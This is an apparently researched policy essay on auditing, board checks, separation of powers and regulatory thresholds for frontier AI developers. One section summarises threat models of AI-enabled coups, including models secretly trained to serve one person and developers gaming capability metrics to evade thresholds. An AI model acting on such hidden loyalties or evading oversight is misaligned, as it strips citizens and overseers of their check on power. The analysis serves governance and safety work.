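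The paper favors private auditors under public supervision, with a body like the PCAOB whose standards the government would approve. It questions whether most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Its own staffing figures are slight evidence against this. It estimates that METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, has between 21 and 50 staff and that Apollo Research, another, has 15 to 20, while the UK government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The paper also argues that private auditors would keep the government from controlling all the oversight of AI, which doesn't depend on who has more experts.

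### When an audit changes nothing

Even a competent audit does little good if the company decides what the auditor may examine and nobody has to act on the findings. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and pollution control. They concluded that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

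HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired an outside firm to conduct an audit. The firm reviewed the documents for a single assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. HireVue could truthfully say it had been through an outside audit, though the public had learned very little about whether its software treated applicants fairly.

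Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the biggest weakness of AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse for refusing access, because every audit system they studied lets auditors see confidential information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, tests face recognition programs without requiring companies to hand over their models. Outsiders with no contract have exposed serious faults, but companies have threatened some of them with legal action. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying advertisements on its platform.

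Inspectors' skill and their familiarity with a site also affect their findings. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Changing auditors regularly might reduce this leniency, but the evidence is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. That would be hard at a frontier AI developer, whose systems few outsiders understand.

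Raji and colleagues propose that a public board set the rules for AI auditors and discipline them. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay for the work. A register would publish summaries of the results, and people harmed by AI could report the harm to a national database, which would help auditors decide where to look. The 2022 paper is mostly about tools for tasks such as hiring and policing. Its advice on payment and access applies equally to frontier models, but reports of harm are less useful when the main fear is a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

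### METR at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR carried out one of the most thorough outside examinations of a frontier developer so far. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

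METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

The team could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

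This is a question of materiality. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, which would be too small to matter in most accounts. But "not yet by a factor of 2" implies a comfortable margin that the private report didn't support. AI auditors have no rule for deciding when a technically true safety statement is misleading enough to object to.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

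Arthur Andersen had far more to lose by offending Enron than METR does by offending Anthropic. But METR still depends on the companies it examines. Five of them, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given it access and free model use, and any of them could stop.

Anthropic could also remove non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

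This kind of secrecy is normal in auditing, where investors never see the auditor's working papers. Anthropic's reason for it is also plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors. But PCAOB inspectors can read a financial auditor's papers and punish bad work. No public body regularly checks METR's work in this way, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. An overseer with access to the full evidence could also decide whether each redaction was justified, instead of leaving that to the company being examined.

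An auditor's caveats are easily lost in news coverage. The summary of a Scripps News story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

### What the law requires

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and say how they use outside evaluators, but it does not make any developer hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. An earlier Californian bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

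Singer and colleagues say New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. The New York law, as signed in December 2025, relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither law covered harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws could miss some of the harms that worry parents most.

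New York City requires outside audits of hiring software, though not of frontier models. Since 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants have had to get a yearly independent audit for bias and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found published audits at only 18. The law gives employers a lot of room to decide that their software isn't covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many were breaking it. An audit requirement evidently achieves little if companies can decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

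The European Union goes further for frontier models. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing gives a developer a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The Act itself also lets the European Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is closer to a government inspection than to an audit, and it applies whether or not the developer has signed the code.

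### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether those controls work. It had no deadlines until early December, when the administration agreed some with the six companies that had signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a committee of independent directors hold a first compliance review by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

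The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works and help expose gaps in its plans. But an auditor that helps write the standards may later be reluctant to find fault with them.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord doesn't say who counts as a qualified assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep the commitment with a thorough examination and another with a narrow one. Her objection is sound despite her interest, because the history of financial auditing supports it. She wants assessors to disclose their business ties to a client before they start,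 and an independent body to review the quality of their work.

The Accord currently allows a developer to hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work. The administration could close that gap without new legislation by asking the six companies to exclude such firms and to publish each auditor's fees and the scope of its work. It would be harder to stop a company from replacing an auditor that criticised it, because someone other than the company would have to appoint the auditor.

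## Separation of powers: does dividing authority restrain those who build and run AI?

A company that can replace its auditor can dismiss one who criticizes it instead of answering the criticism. James Madison wanted to prevent a similar problem in government when he defended the proposed US Constitution in 1788. He thought that one office could restrain a stronger one only if the stronger office didn't control the jobs and pay of the people in the weaker one. Some AI companies now have boards, trusts or committees that are supposed to restrain their executives, and some scholars want to balance power across society in a similar way.

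### From Montesquieu to Madison

The best-known source of the doctrine is *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), in which the French nobleman Montesquieu divided government into the powers to make laws, to deal with other countries, and to punish crimes or settle disputes. He thought nobody would be free if one person or body held any two of these powers.

Stewart (2002), who translated Montesquieu's notes on England, says many lawyers misread Montesquieu as wanting three completely separate branches of government. Montesquieu wanted ordinary citizens to take short turns as judges, and he left the courts out of his balance of power. That balance was between the king, the lords and the commons, who all had to consent to a new law. He knew from his visit to England that its politics was corrupt. On Stewart's reading, his solution was to spread power among corrupt people so that they would tend to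 keep one another honest.

When critics complained that the proposed Constitution mixed the branches together, Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* that Montesquieu had never ruled out all overlap. *The Federalist 48* goes further and argues that the branches will stay separate only if they overlap enough for each to have some control over the others. Levin's *The Separation of Powers* gives examples besides the president's veto: the Senate has to approve treaties, and Congress can remove judges and presidents. These powers let a branch defend itself without taking over another branch's work.

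According to *The Federalist 51*, the separation of powers requires that the members of each branch have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. Madison made an exception for judges, because the job needs special skills and because permanent tenure would soon end any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. He also wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so officials need both the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use them.

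Madison didn't think an absolute veto was enough to protect a weak office. He expected its holder to be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and feared the holder might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He thought the weaker office should also have an ally inside the stronger one.

Separation of powers also needs rules that everyone accepts and somebody to enforce them. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do so, and he returned them at once. The Court had no troops to enforce its ruling, so it relied on a constitution that both sides accepted and on the likelihood that officials would follow the ruling if the president didn't.

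### Why separate the functions at all?

Waldron wants a reason for separating functions that doesn't depend on vetoes or on spreading power. He complains that Montesquieu offered little more than tautologies, and he finds a better argument in John Locke. Locke argued that lawmakers who must obey their own laws have a reason to make them fair, but lose that reason if they also control enforcement, because they can then exempt themselves.

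Locke's argument applies quite well to AI developers' safety policies. If the executives who want to launch a model can also rewrite the standard it has to meet, they may follow that standard only when it's convenient. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such models to exclude theft by certain employees with access to the systems that process the models. The old standard may well have been unrealistic, but Anthropic was changing a standard that it had to meet itself.

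Waldron sees some value in keeping the functions separate even when one person performs them all. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges tried some criminal cases without juries. A judge would formally instruct himself on the law, as he would have instructed a jury, then decide the facts, and only then pass sentence if the defendant was guilty. A developer could easily copy this by fixing its threshold before anyone sees the test results and recording the findings before anyone discusses a launch date. Waldron accepts that such self-discipline isn't enough by itself, because people sometimes fail to keep to it.

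The same principle protects developers from the state. Waldron retells the story of how a nobleman's servants beat up Voltaire, who was then imprisoned for complaining. Waldron says that even if Voltaire had deserved a beating, a general law and a hearing should have come first. The export controls that surprised Anthropic in 2026 failed the first of these requirements, if the Cato Institute is right that companies had no clear public standard to follow.

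In *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It* (2025), the law professor Cass Sunstein points out that the separation of powers is six rules, because each of the three branches must keep out of the work of the other two. He thinks each rule needs its own defence and depends on a judgment about how particular institutions will behave. For example, Congress can make something a crime, but prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone. This protects liberty, because two bodies have to act before the state punishes a person. But the same requirement leaves people breathing dirty air if the officials who should enforce a clean air law are lazy or beholden to polluters.

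Requiring two bodies to agree makes an action harder to take, so whether it restrains AI developers depends on which action needs agreement. If a developer's chief executive and head of safety must both approve a release, either of them can keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic's draft bill instead requires an agency and a court to agree before the government can block a release, so if they disagree, the developer can release the model.

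### When one party holds every office

In a 2006 article, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that members of Congress mostly defend their party, rather than Congress itself as Madison expected. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they consider it a fantasy that Congress will seriously check a president whose party controls it, and the American government has been under single-party control more often than not since 1832. They don't expect the courts to provide that check either, because judges usually uphold what a president does with Congress's permission or silent consent. They proposed giving the minority party tools such as the power to demand documents and testimony.

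New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* makes a similar argument about President Trump's first term, adding that mainly liberal judges challenged his administration. Sunstein thought Levinson and Pildes overstated their case in places, citing Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who tried without much success to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president. The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that disagreements within a party matter too, so knowing which party holds which branch isn't enough.

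South Korea offers evidence for both views. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution let a majority of the Assembly end martial law, and within three hours 190 of its 300 members had got into the building and voted unanimously to end it. Levinson and Pildes would have predicted this, because opposition parties held most of the seats. But 18 members of Yoon's own party also voted to end it. If his party had held a majority and stayed loyal, the Assembly might not have stopped him.

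An AI company's executives, staff and investors often own shares in it, so they all gain when it grows. The company can therefore resemble a government in which one party holds every office. Even if its charter gives them separate roles, they may have little reason to use those roles to restrain one another.

### OpenAI's board

On paper, OpenAI had an unusually strong check in 2023. The board of a non-profit controlled the company, and the board's duty to the mission of benefiting humanity came before any duty to investors. The board chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive.

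On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public hardly any details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

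The directors met several of Madison's conditions. Altman couldn't dismiss them alone, and they had a clear legal power. But they had no allies among the people whose cooperation the company needed. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Money probably wasn't their only motive for opposing the board, since many trusted Altman and thought the directors had behaved incompetently. Madison's doubts about absolute vetoes also fit the case. Dismissing the chief executive was so drastic that it united nearly everyone against the board. An outside investigation, or a delay to a particular product, might have been easier to defend.

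It is hard to tell from the episode whether the directors were right. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its powers, that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal, and that the dispute hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. If she was right, the board lacked reliable knowledge of what the other side was doing, which every check on power requires.

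Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also kept a safety committee that could halt the release of a model. Almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, so one could hardly act as a check on the other. The chair of the safety committee, however, sat only on the Foundation's board.

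The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated some of these terms. Their involvement may matter more than the structure itself, because they don't work for OpenAI or own its shares, and they can go to court if the company breaks its promises. The board had no such outside enforcer on its side during those five days in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust and the new committees

In September 2023, Anthropic described a different arrangement, a Long-Term Benefit Trust designed to choose a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trust is a small group of people who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

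The trustees meet Madison's tests on pay and appointment better than most company directors do. But they can't block a release themselves and can only choose directors who might. Those directors depend on executives for most of their information. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Large majorities can also amend the US Constitution, so the shareholders' power isn't damning in itself. But an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, whose interests differ. Shareholders have a strong common interest, and they are most likely to agree to weaken the trust when it costs them money. OpenAI's board looked powerful until it tried to dismiss Altman, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's trust would do better in a similar conflict.

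The White House Accord also relies on boards, whose committees of independent directors are due to hold their first compliance reviews by the end of January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the voluntary framework binding.

An independent director doesn't work for the company but has much less job security than a judge, because shareholders elect directors and can replace them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the votes, so he could replace any director who opposed him. A committee there couldn't hold out against him for long, but it might still do useful work by asking questions that executives would rather avoid and putting the answers on record.

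Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". The companies could rely less on policing themselves by promising to tell the government whenever they overrule or remove a committee member, and to publish the member's reasons for objecting. They could also borrow from Levinson and Pildes and let any two directors order an outside investigation, so that a majority loyal to the chief executive couldn't block one.

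### Four powers in balance

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would apply Madison's idea far beyond company boards. Their table shows how four actors (people, businesses, states and AI systems) can check one another. People can restrain businesses by striking, suing or shopping elsewhere. States can restrain AI systems by banning them or requiring a way to switch them off, and businesses can do so by controlling the systems' training data.

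Some proposed remedies would give power to local people. Communities could refuse to have an AI system in their area, and a system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. Other remedies are for central governments, which would ban AI from deciding matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Governments would also build their own AI so that they didn't have to rely entirely on companies.

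A town with a legal veto would have the kind of defence that Madison wanted. But the table also lists lobbying, political donations and regulatory capture as ways for businesses to check the state, and manipulating people's choices as a way for AI to check people. These are all forms of influence, but it is odd to count them as safeguards, since a business that captures its regulator has escaped a check.

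AI systems also aren't independent of the companies that make them. Unlike a president, who can't rewrite a senator's opinions, a developer can retrain its model. Treating the company and its model as two separate powers could therefore give the company control of both. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down many students at disadvantaged schools, and the government dropped it after a public outcry. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues present this as a failure of authority delegated to a machine. It was also a familiar case of the public forcing a government to reverse its own decision.

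The scheme also has no one to settle disputes. American officials who disagree about their powers can go to court and argue about the same constitution, but Google, France and a chatbot share no such court or document. Even among three branches of one government, people dispute the idea of a proper balance, and *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* criticises the usual legal theory for relying on it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest watching measures such as market concentration and public trust, and acting when one crosses a threshold, but they don't settle who would choose the threshold or act on it. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

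### A company is not a state

All these comparisons face the objection that a company isn't a government. OpenAI can't imprison people or tax them. Its customers can use another chatbot, and its staff can resign. Courts and legislatures can restrain it from outside without dividing it into branches. Waldron's argument is also weaker for companies, because it mostly concerns what should happen before the state uses force against someone.

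Madison thought the use of rival interests ran through "the whole system of human affairs, private as well as public". A business that requires two signatures on a large cheque divides power for much the same reason he did. This is sensible even if the business doesn't resemble a state in other ways.

The freedom to leave also protects people less than it seems to. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients may never have been the developer's customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. The freedom to resign was a powerful check at OpenAI in 2023, but staff used it to support the chief executive, and their threat to leave defeated the only body inside the company that could overrule him.

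The law is a much better answer to worries about company power, as long as the state can still enforce it. Most companies will never be powerful enough to challenge the state's ability to do so, but some researchers think a company or a politician in control of very capable AI might be.

### People who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even the most powerful rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can resign, leak documents or work slowly. If AI could do these people's jobs, a leader would need the cooperation of only the few people who controlled the AI.

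The night of martial law in Seoul shows what might be lost. The commander of South Korea's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly, and that he hadn't done so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the Assembly's vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly. The Assembly had the legal power to end martial law, but its members could use that power only because soldiers and police let them in.

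Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everybody. A small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Executives at a leading developer would be well placed to do either of the last two, because they have access to new models before customers and the government do.

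The number of people involved matters as well as their character. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officers to obey it, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If ten copies of one model replace them, all deciding the same way, and there is a 20% chance that the model's training makes it refuse, the chance of full obedience is 80%. These figures are invented, and real officers' decisions aren't fully independent because they watch what their colleagues do, but a ruler who has to persuade many people still runs many separate risks of failure.

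The argument depends on machines being able to replace people in most of the work of taking and holding power. Arresting a parliament, for example, takes people or very capable robots, as well as software. AI might replace analysts, administrators and programmers much sooner, and that alone could weaken one check inside AI companies, the staff's ability to threaten to resign. That threat was decisive at OpenAI in 2023 because the company would have been nearly worthless without its staff. The more of a developer's research its models do, the less it has to fear from employees who threaten to leave over something dangerous.

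AI could also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. A model has no family or career to threaten, and a developer could train it to reject such orders from anyone, including the developer's own executives. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules of this kind, along with outside checks for secret loyalties in the models. They also recommend that armies use several AI systems from different suppliers, so that no single person could corrupt them all.

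These proposals return to the separation of powers in a more practical form. Whoever can change a military model's instructions has something like command of every soldier the model replaces. A government could require one body to set the model's rules, another to train it and a third to test it, and require all three to approve any change before it takes effect. Madison's conditions would still apply, so the three bodies would offer little protection if the same president could dismiss all their heads.

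It would also be hard to write down what the model should refuse. Yoon claimed that the constitution allowed him to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court didn't rule on that until four months later. A model told to obey only lawful orders would have had to decide within minutes whether the declaration was lawful. Many of the soldiers in Seoul moved slowly and avoided using force while the lawmakers voted, without deciding that question.

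## Can oversight keep up with systems that change, spread and cross borders?

South Korea's Assembly overruled a president within three hours. Drug agencies and auditors work far more slowly, so a government that copied either would struggle to keep up with AI. An overseer also needs to know which models exist and have some power over the people who have them, including those in other countries.

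### A yearly review and a new model every few weeks

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable*). It published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 after 84 days and released Fable 5.2 another 69 days later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Other models came out in between, including Sonnet 5 on 30 June (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*), Opus 5 on 24 July and Sonnet 5.5 in September.

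The FDA aims to decide on an application for an entirely new drug about a year after submission, or about eight months after if the drug has priority. If Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for priority review under the same schedule on its launch date, the decision would have been due in February 2027. Anthropic had already replaced the model twice by November 2026.

A yearly audit would do no better. Large American companies have 60 days after the end of their financial year to publish audited accounts. An AI audit on that timetable might report a fault in Fable 5 almost nine months after the launch. Even METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, longer than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

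Reviews of new releases would also miss Anthropic's strongest models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's internal capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Developers partly choose this pace. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A regulator with a veto would also change the pace, because developers would probably save up improvements for fewer, larger releases. But if each review took a year, users would wait a long time for better models, and developers would have a strong reason to keep using new ones internally.

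Overseers in older fields also have to keep up with change, but their problem is milder. A bank, for instance, can change its investments the day after an inspection, whereas an AI developer can replace its entire product several times during one review.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want each finding to include the assumptions it rests on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

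Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safeguards stop a model from giving serious help with biological weapons. The finding might hold only while the developer keeps the same filters and gives the model no new tools, and nobody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards. If the developer then let the model order laboratory supplies, the finding would lapse, and customers would know to stop relying on it.

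Auditors who started from scratch each time would struggle to keep their findings valid, so the proposal sets different timetables for different parts of a company. At regular intervals, auditors would examine in depth whatever changes slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes.

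Financial markets already have a similar rule. When a listed American company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, it must disclose this within four business days. That rule mostly deals with accounts that were wrong from the start, whereas a correct finding about AI can become wrong within a month.

The developer will usually be the first to know that an assumption has failed, and may prefer not to say so. Auditors would need direct access to the company's systems, or the law would have to require the company to tell them. Losing a valid audit finding would also need to have consequences. If hospitals could buy only models with a current finding, the developer would lose sales when its finding lapsed. Without some such consequence, it could carry on as before.

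Outside evaluators based at an AI company could notice changes sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has made the same commitment, and Anthropic also supports waiting some days before using a newly trained internal model for AI capabilities research, so that evaluators can look at it first. This would fix much of the timing problem. But the evaluators would be there by invitation, so a company that disliked their reports could presumably ask them to leave.

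### Checking every answer

Sawaf considers even frequent reviews too slow. Red-teaming before release provides no ongoing check once people are using a model, and logs record harm only after it has happened. Developers' own filters work in real time, but the developer can change or remove them.

Sawaf's proposed outside layer would read each request before the model received it, and each answer or action before it took effect. Governments would write its rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

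Nobody has tested this design. Sawaf leaves the technical details to a companion paper and the question of whether it works to later research. With so many requests to check, even a very accurate layer would cause problems. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a day and one in a million is seriously dangerous. If the layer catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will stop 990 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones each day. Only about one in a thousand blocked requests will be dangerous, and ten dangerous requests will still get through daily. A developer's own filters have the same problem, but the developer can adjust them without asking a government.

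The layer would also read everything people type to a chatbot, under rules written by the state. A government could use it to look for critics as well as terrorists. The layer could check only traffic that passed through it, so someone running an open-weight model on their own computer could avoid it.

Rules imposed from outside already operate at machine speed in some markets. American stock exchanges halt trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. But the exchange's computer only has to compare two numbers. Sawaf's layer would have to judge whether a question about bacteria came from a student or from someone planning an attack. That would be its main difficulty, and working at machine speed would make it harder.

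### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has found a way to oversee some medical devices that keep changing. It lets the maker of an AI device apply for approval of future changes along with the device itself, in what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. It works like this:

1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make.
2. It describes how it will make and test each change, and what result the new version must achieve.
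3. It assesses the risks and benefits of the changes.
4. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application. Other significant changes still need one.

For example, the maker of a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new machines. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of images. If a version found only 93%, hospitals would keep using the old one.

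This is good evidence that an old institution can adapt. Drug approval has adapted too. Flu vaccine makers change the strains in their vaccines most years, and the FDA doesn't make them repeat the large trials, because the method of manufacture stays the same.

However, the adaptation was slow. The FDA published the idea for AI devices in April 2019, Congress gave it a clear legal basis in December 2022, and the final guidance came out in December 2024. In that time, ChatGPT launched and gained hundreds of millions of users.

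The scheme also works only if the maker can say in advance what will change. Such a plan could have covered part of the change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, such as the increase of up to 30% in writing speed. But Anthropic also reported that during testing the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The company could hardly have listed such abilities in advance, with a test for each.

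Advance approval therefore suits new filters, repairs and small rounds of fine-tuning much better than a new model. A regulator could go further and approve any update that stayed below fixed scores on tests of hacking and biology, but it would then rely heavily on tests that may miss the danger.

### Which models should a regulator look at?

Before a regulator can examine a model, it has to know that the model exists and decide whether it matters. Laws often use the amount of computing that went into training, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters that trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

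6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is just under 10²⁶, the threshold in both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Training at that scale is also hard to hide, because it would occupy about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for roughly three months.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave lawmakers a reason to doubt that line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone replied that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

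Anthropic would remain subject to SB 53 if even one of its models were above the law's threshold, but the requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model wouldn't cover its models below the threshold. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold wouldn't be subject to the law. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company could do this and still keep up with the frontier, because better methods now account for so much of the progress.

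Anthropic has asked since June for a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. This comparison reflects well on his own company, and it is a guess because he can't see competitors' figures.

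Cutting the threshold tenfold would help for about two years if the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. It would also bring in projects that need only about 3,000 chips for three months. Many more organisations can afford projects of that size, and such projects are easier to hide. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licensing. The LessWrong post raises the same worry about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips.

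Banking rules have long had a milder version of this weakness. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed the following March. Size was still a reasonable guide to which banks mattered, but regulators also needed others.

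AI regulators have several to choose from, each with its own faults. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan objected that the measure leaves out what a model learns in later training. 机器之心 gives his figures for three OpenAI models:

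| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also noted that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. To look weaker on tests of ability, the developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat.

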